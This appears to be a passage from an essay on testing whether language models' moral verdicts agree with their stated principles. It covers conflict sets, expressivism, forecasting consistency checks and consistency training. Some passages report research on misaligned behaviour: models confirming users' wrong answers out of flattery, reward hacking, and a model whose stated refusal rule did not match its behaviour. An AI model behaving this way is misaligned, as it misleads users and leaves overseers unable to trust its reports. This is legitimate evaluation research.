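Rawls's conditions have rough equivalents for a language model. A tester can state the relevant facts in full, let the model reason before it answers, and avoid pressure or hints about the preferred verdict. Asking for verdicts and principles in separate sessions keeps them from influencing each other during the test, but it can't undo any such influence from training.

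According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to write training data for later models, including material that explains the constitution, replies that accord with its values, and rankings of possible replies. One document can therefore shape both the principles a model states and the verdicts it gives. If the two agree, that is evidence of thorough training, but the verdicts lend the principles little extra support, for the same reason that a background theory adds no support if it rests on the judgement it is meant to defend.

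Asking the model whether it agrees with its constitution is circular in the same way. A web page also titled *Claude's Constitution*, which reproduces results from Anthropic's evaluation, reports that Claude Mythos Preview endorsed the document in all 25 of its responses. Every response also raised the problem that the document had shaped the model judging it. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, raised this problem in 13 of 25 responses. The concern is sound, but training may have produced it too.

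People are in a milder version of this position. They usually learn their principles and their early verdicts from the same parents and teachers, but they later meet cases that nobody prepared them for. Language models also learn from much text that their developers didn't write, which is why Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. A model's principles and verdicts probably share many of their sources, but not all.

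More independent judgements could come from the base model, before it is trained on the developer's principles. A proposal in political philosophy similarly tests theories against the public's verdicts, because philosophers' own verdicts may already reflect their theories. But the finished model may no longer hold the base model's views, so a clash between them would show only that training had changed something.

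A developer could learn more by leaving a gap in the training data. It could train one copy of a model on a general principle about deception and on example replies about every kind of deception except lies told to spare someone's feelings, then train another copy on the examples alone. If only the copy trained on the principle gives the verdicts on scarves and bad poems that the principle implies, the principle has influenced verdicts that the developer didn't supply. If both copies give those verdicts, they probably learned them from the examples or from ordinary human writing, and the principle may have had no effect.

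## What a failed or a passed test shows

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, wherever the model learned them. Fluri and colleagues generalize this argument. A tester looks for questions whose true answers must be related in a certain way, whatever those answers are. If the model's answers aren't related in that way, at least one of them is wrong.

In the meat example, a model makes a mistake if it accepts the principle and the bridging premise but denies that the purchase is wrong. This holds even if nobody knows the true answer to any of the three questions.

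### From chess to forecasting

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. Rotating or mirroring a board makes no difference to the outcome if no pawns are left and neither king can castle. But when they rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them. They also had GPT-4 forecast events and their opposites. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points in 10.9% of pairs. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo denied a suspect bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

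The bail check relies on the researchers' principle that a worse criminal record never counts in favour of bail. If a model fails the check, this proves that it made a mistake if the principle is true, even if the model doesn't accept it, but proves nothing if the principle is false. A contradiction among the model's own answers proves a mistake whether or not that principle is true.

Unlike moral verdicts, forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* to test whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts. For example, a forecaster that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election would lose money to such a bettor whoever won.

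Paleka and colleagues found that violations of a rule about conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction websites, and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the simple check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so forecasters that did worse on this check tended to be slightly more accurate on the news questions. They tested few forecasters, and they note that stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

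Easy checks also stop being informative as models improve. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did very well on two simple checks. Correcting inconsistent forecasts is harder than finding them, according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), because a change that makes forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. The paper's method, which re-examines the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts, improved both consistency and accuracy. That is a reason to ask a model why it gave two conflicting moral answers before deciding which one to change.

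No later event shows whether a moral verdict was right, so nobody can calculate these correlations for moral answers. The forecasting results make it plausible that more consistent moral judges are better on average, but they also suggest that this depends heavily on which consistency check is used.

### How many mistakes a failure proves

The members of a minimal conflict set can't all be true, so at least one is false. If a tester finds *k* conflict sets, no two of which share a statement, then at least *k* of the model's answers are false, because each set must contain a different false answer. For example, separate conflicts about meat, promises and organ donation would show that at least three answers are false.

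Conflict sets that overlap prove fewer mistakes than sets that don't. The conflicts about meat and fur both contain the principle about needless suffering, so one mistake in that principle could explain both. Even twenty conflicts that all contain it would prove only one mistake.

Counting separate sets can also undercount mistakes. Suppose a model says in three sessions that Ruth must get the only available kidney, that Sam must, and that Tara must. Each pair of answers is a conflict set, but any two of these sets share an answer, so counting separate sets proves only one mistake. But at least two of the answers are false, since at most one can be true.

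The size of the smallest repair, two here, is the correct lower bound on the number of false answers. If the model withdrew every false answer, the remaining answers would be consistent, because true statements always are. The false answers therefore form a repair, though not always a minimal one, so there are at least as many of them as there are answers in the smallest repair. A MaxSAT solver finds the size of the smallest repair if the tester gives every answer the same weight. If the smallest repair for 320 answers contains 12, then at most 308 of the answers (about 96%) are true, and the real share could be much lower.

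A failed test doesn't show which answers are false, or even that the mistake is a moral one. The model may be right about suffering and about the purchase but wrong about what happens on farms. But if the case description stipulates the bridging premise, or good evidence supports it, the mistake has to be in the principle or the verdict.

The proof also requires that the formulas match the answers, since a careless translation can introduce a contradiction. A slip in a single run is still a false answer, but it doesn't show that the model's usual answers conflict. Proof of a mistake doesn't always show that the model is at fault, as the preface paradox illustrates. The answers must also be capable of being true or false, which some philosophers deny of moral answers.

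### If there are no moral truths

*Error theorists* hold that moral statements are meant to describe facts but that nothing is right or wrong. On their view, the principle about needless suffering is false, so the test correctly indicates that the conflict set contains a false statement. But this result is uninformative, because on their view every claim that something is wrong is false.

A more serious difficulty comes from *expressivists*, who hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a fact. If moral answers are neither true nor false, a contradiction can't show that one of them is false.

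An expressivist can read the result of the test by comparing the model's answers to orders, which are neither true nor false but can still conflict. Nobody can obey both "shut the window" and "leave the window open". If the smallest repair contains 12 answers, the model has to give up at least 12 commitments before the rest can guide anyone consistently.

This reply works best when one answer requires what another forbids. If a model tells Ana both that she must report Ben and that she must not, she can't comply with both. If it tells her that reporting him is wrong and also that it is permissible, she can comply with both answers by keeping quiet, since she doesn't have to do what is merely permissible. But the advice still fails her, because it doesn't settle whether reporting him is an option, which is what she asked.

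Expressivists need an account of moral logic for their own purposes. Peter Geach pointed out that someone can say "if lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong" without expressing disapproval of lying. Yet anyone who accepts both this sentence and that lying is wrong has to accept that getting your brother to lie is wrong. Expressivists have offered several explanations of why such inferences are valid. Any successful explanation will also cover the inference from a principle and a bridging premise to a verdict.

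Relativists think moral statements are true or false only relative to some standard, such as a society's customs. A model might call eating beef permissible by one society's standard and wrong by another's, and both answers could be true. The tester should therefore ask every question about the same standard, or ask for the model's own view throughout.

Many people hold none of these views. They think some moral answers are true but that nobody has a generally accepted way of establishing which. On their view, a contradiction in a model's answers still implies an error, because that inference doesn't require anyone to know the true answers.

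### Why a pass proves much less

If two experts give different answers to a test question, they can't both be right. If they agree on every question, they may be right about everything or wrong about everything. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) bases a system for evaluating AI judges on this asymmetry. If two models disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions that have true answers, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so one of them has made at least 15. However often the models agree, their agreement doesn't guarantee that any of their shared answers are correct.

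A single model's consistency has the same limitation, because prejudices can support each other as well as sound judgements can. For example, if a model holds that only its user's interests matter and approves of every fraud that benefits the user, its principle and verdicts agree perfectly.

Vague principles make the test even easier to pass. A model can accept "Treat people with respect" and give almost any verdict without contradicting it, because the principle rules out nothing until someone specifies what respect requires.

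Sometimes a model's principles and verdicts agree because of the test's format. If a model quotes a principle and derives a verdict from it in the same reply, the two will normally match, but the principle may still have no influence on the model's verdicts when nobody has mentioned it. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence and found none that investigated whether the models' stated justifications were the real basis of their verdicts.

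A model that refuses to answer can't contradict itself, so the tester should record a refusal as "no result" rather than a pass. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues note that a forecasting program that answers 50% to every question passes several of their consistency checks.

Even a model that answers everything may have faults that the tester's cases don't reveal. If it passes 300 checks chosen at random, its long-run failure rate on checks of that kind could still be about 1%, and its failure rate on unusual cases could be far higher. When Fluri and colleagues used a search program to look for positions that would confuse the chess engine Leela, its evaluation changed by more than 0.75 in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.01% for random positions. A tester should similarly search for difficult moral cases instead of relying on a random sample.

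### How far to change one's mind

A pass can still be some evidence of good judgement. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is a *sound* judge, meaning its moral judgement is generally good, though not perfect, and that 90% of sound judges and 70% of unsound ones pass a test. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

If 100 of 200 models are sound, 90 sound models and 70 unsound ones would pass. The probability that a passing model is sound is therefore 90 ÷ 160, or about 0.56. Ten sound models and 30 unsound ones would fail, so a failure lowers the probability to 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A failure proves that the model made a mistake, but not that it is unsound, because sound models sometimes contradict themselves too.

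The result depends on how well the test separates the two groups:

| Sound judges that pass | Unsound judges that pass | Probability of soundness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Unsound judges might fail more often on a harder test with specific principles and unfamiliar cases, as in the 30% row. Bad translations could make sound judges fail as often as unsound ones, as in the bottom row, and then neither a pass nor a failure would help distinguish them.

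Repeating the test helps only if each repetition can detect something new. Five passes would raise the probability to 0.78 if the results were independent within each kind of judge. But a model that passes because its principles are vague will pass all five tests for the same reason, so the later passes add no evidence.

### What training for consistency can hide

Training can increase the share of unsound judges that pass, which moves a test towards the row where both groups pass 90% of the time. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a limited example. They trained a small Gemma model on their dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded those it judged better. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would improve its judgement.

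They then tested the model on other material. They also tried giving the untrained model four carefully chosen examples of good answers in its prompt:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sided with the narrator of a quarrel | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
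| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

After training, the order of the options affected the model's verdicts on ambiguous cases less than half as often as before. The model scored three points lower on the fables, but this is weak evidence that its moral judgement got worse, because choosing a fable's moral is closer to reading comprehension than to judging conduct. It still sided with the narrator almost as often as before, which is better evidence that its judgement didn't improve.

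The experiment measured whether the model's verdicts stayed the same when the options were reordered. It didn't test entailment, because the researchers didn't ask the model which principles it accepted. A model that gives the same bad verdict in both orders passes, and the researchers warn that consistency checks would hide the risk of relying on it. Checks that only reorder the options would hide that risk, but retelling the quarrel from the other person's side could expose it. If both accounts give the same facts, and the model tells each person that they are in the right and the other is in the wrong, its verdicts contradict each other.

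The gain in stability didn't extend to all of the model's tasks. When it judged which of two human-written arguments was better, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, once in each of three setups, but in all three its verdicts became more stable while it sided with the narrator at least as often as before.

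Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several attempts in forecasting, including one that reduced violations by fine-tuning a model to agree with itself. Whether this improves the model depends on what it already does consistently. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave 108 models various faults and applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Depending on the method, training reduced this flattery in only 12–42% of runs, and it usually made the flattery worse. Training was more likely to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task.

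Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that appear erratically and strengthens stable ones. Further tests showed that much of the suppression came simply from training the models on their own output, which complicates this explanation. Even so, a developer who trains a model to pass a moral consistency test should check whether a stable fault has become harder to remove.

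A developer can also make principles and behaviour agree by changing either one. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model said it would refuse requests that encourage discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The paper's method can train the model either to refuse such requests or to state a weaker rule that permits them. Training the behaviour reduced the model's failures on a standard set of harmful requests from 15.0% to 0.5%. Training the rules made them describe the model's behaviour more accurately, and another model's success in using them to predict refusals rose from 36% to 92%.

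Rules that accurately describe a model's behaviour are useful even when that behaviour is bad, because a user can decide not to rely on the model. But a tester who sees only that the rule and the behaviour agree after training can't tell whether the model has started refusing or has dropped its rule that it would refuse. The test report should therefore include the model's stated principles from before and after training.

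### Keeping principles and cases out of training

A model may learn to pass particular checks without becoming more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded ones. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy chosen rules. This made the forecasts more consistent on those rules, but didn't reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy.

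Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent on some kinds of questions and less consistent on others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training on the outcomes of past events reduced a forecasting model's inconsistency by 15% overall but raised it by 46% on questions about an event and its opposite. A test that used only those questions would have suggested that training had made the model less consistent.

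The usual protection is to keep some of the test secret and out of training. Pres and colleagues kept back 84 requests from the categories they trained on, as well as two whole categories out of ten. A moral test could keep back three kinds of material:

- **New cases under a trained principle.** If training covered lies about money, the test could use lies about health.
- **New principles.** If training covered lying and theft, the test could ask about promises.
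- **New forms of question.** If training always went from premises to a verdict, the test could start from a rejected verdict and ask which premise to withdraw.

Success on new cases suggests that the model has learned to apply a particular principle, while success on new principles suggests a more general ability to apply principles. The cases should differ in substance, not just wording, or the model may recognise them. Paleka and colleagues also suggest choosing checks at random during training, or having a second program devise checks that the model is likely to fail, so that the model can't just learn to pass a fixed list.

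The tester should also compare how many principles the model accepts before and after training. A model could lower its violation rate on new material by replacing firm principles with vague ones, or by answering "it depends" more often. A model with terrible principles can also apply them consistently to cases it has never seen, so secret material doesn't guard against bad values. To detect bad values, the test needs some substantive moral judgements, such as verdicts on a few cases where almost everyone agrees.

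### Where nobody agrees on the answers

Most researchers still compare models' moral verdicts with an answer key. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 52 of the 69 studies (75%) did this, and 28 (41%) measured consistency. Only ten (15%) examined whether verdicts were reasonable without requiring them to match a particular answer.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so whoever writes an answer key has to combine conflicting opinions. Different ways of combining them produce different keys. The combined opinions can also contradict each other even if every annotator is consistent. A model's majority answers can do the same even if its answers under each wording are consistent. No consistent model could fully match a key that contradicts itself.

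They propose holding a model to the standard that people hold each other to in a society with many moral views. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and it should be able to give adequate reasons for them. It should also treat morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be reasonable ones. Consistency is only one part of this standard, and someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable or adequate. But those decisions leave more room for disagreement than an answer key with a single verdict for every case.

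Consistency is useful even to people who reject a model's principles. If the model's verdicts reliably follow from its stated principles, these people can predict its advice, decide when not to ask for it, and challenge the principle instead of arguing about each case. For example, a hospital that disagrees with a model's principle about past drinking would know not to use the model to allocate kidneys. If the model's verdicts had little to do with its stated principles, the hospital would have to check its advice for each patient.
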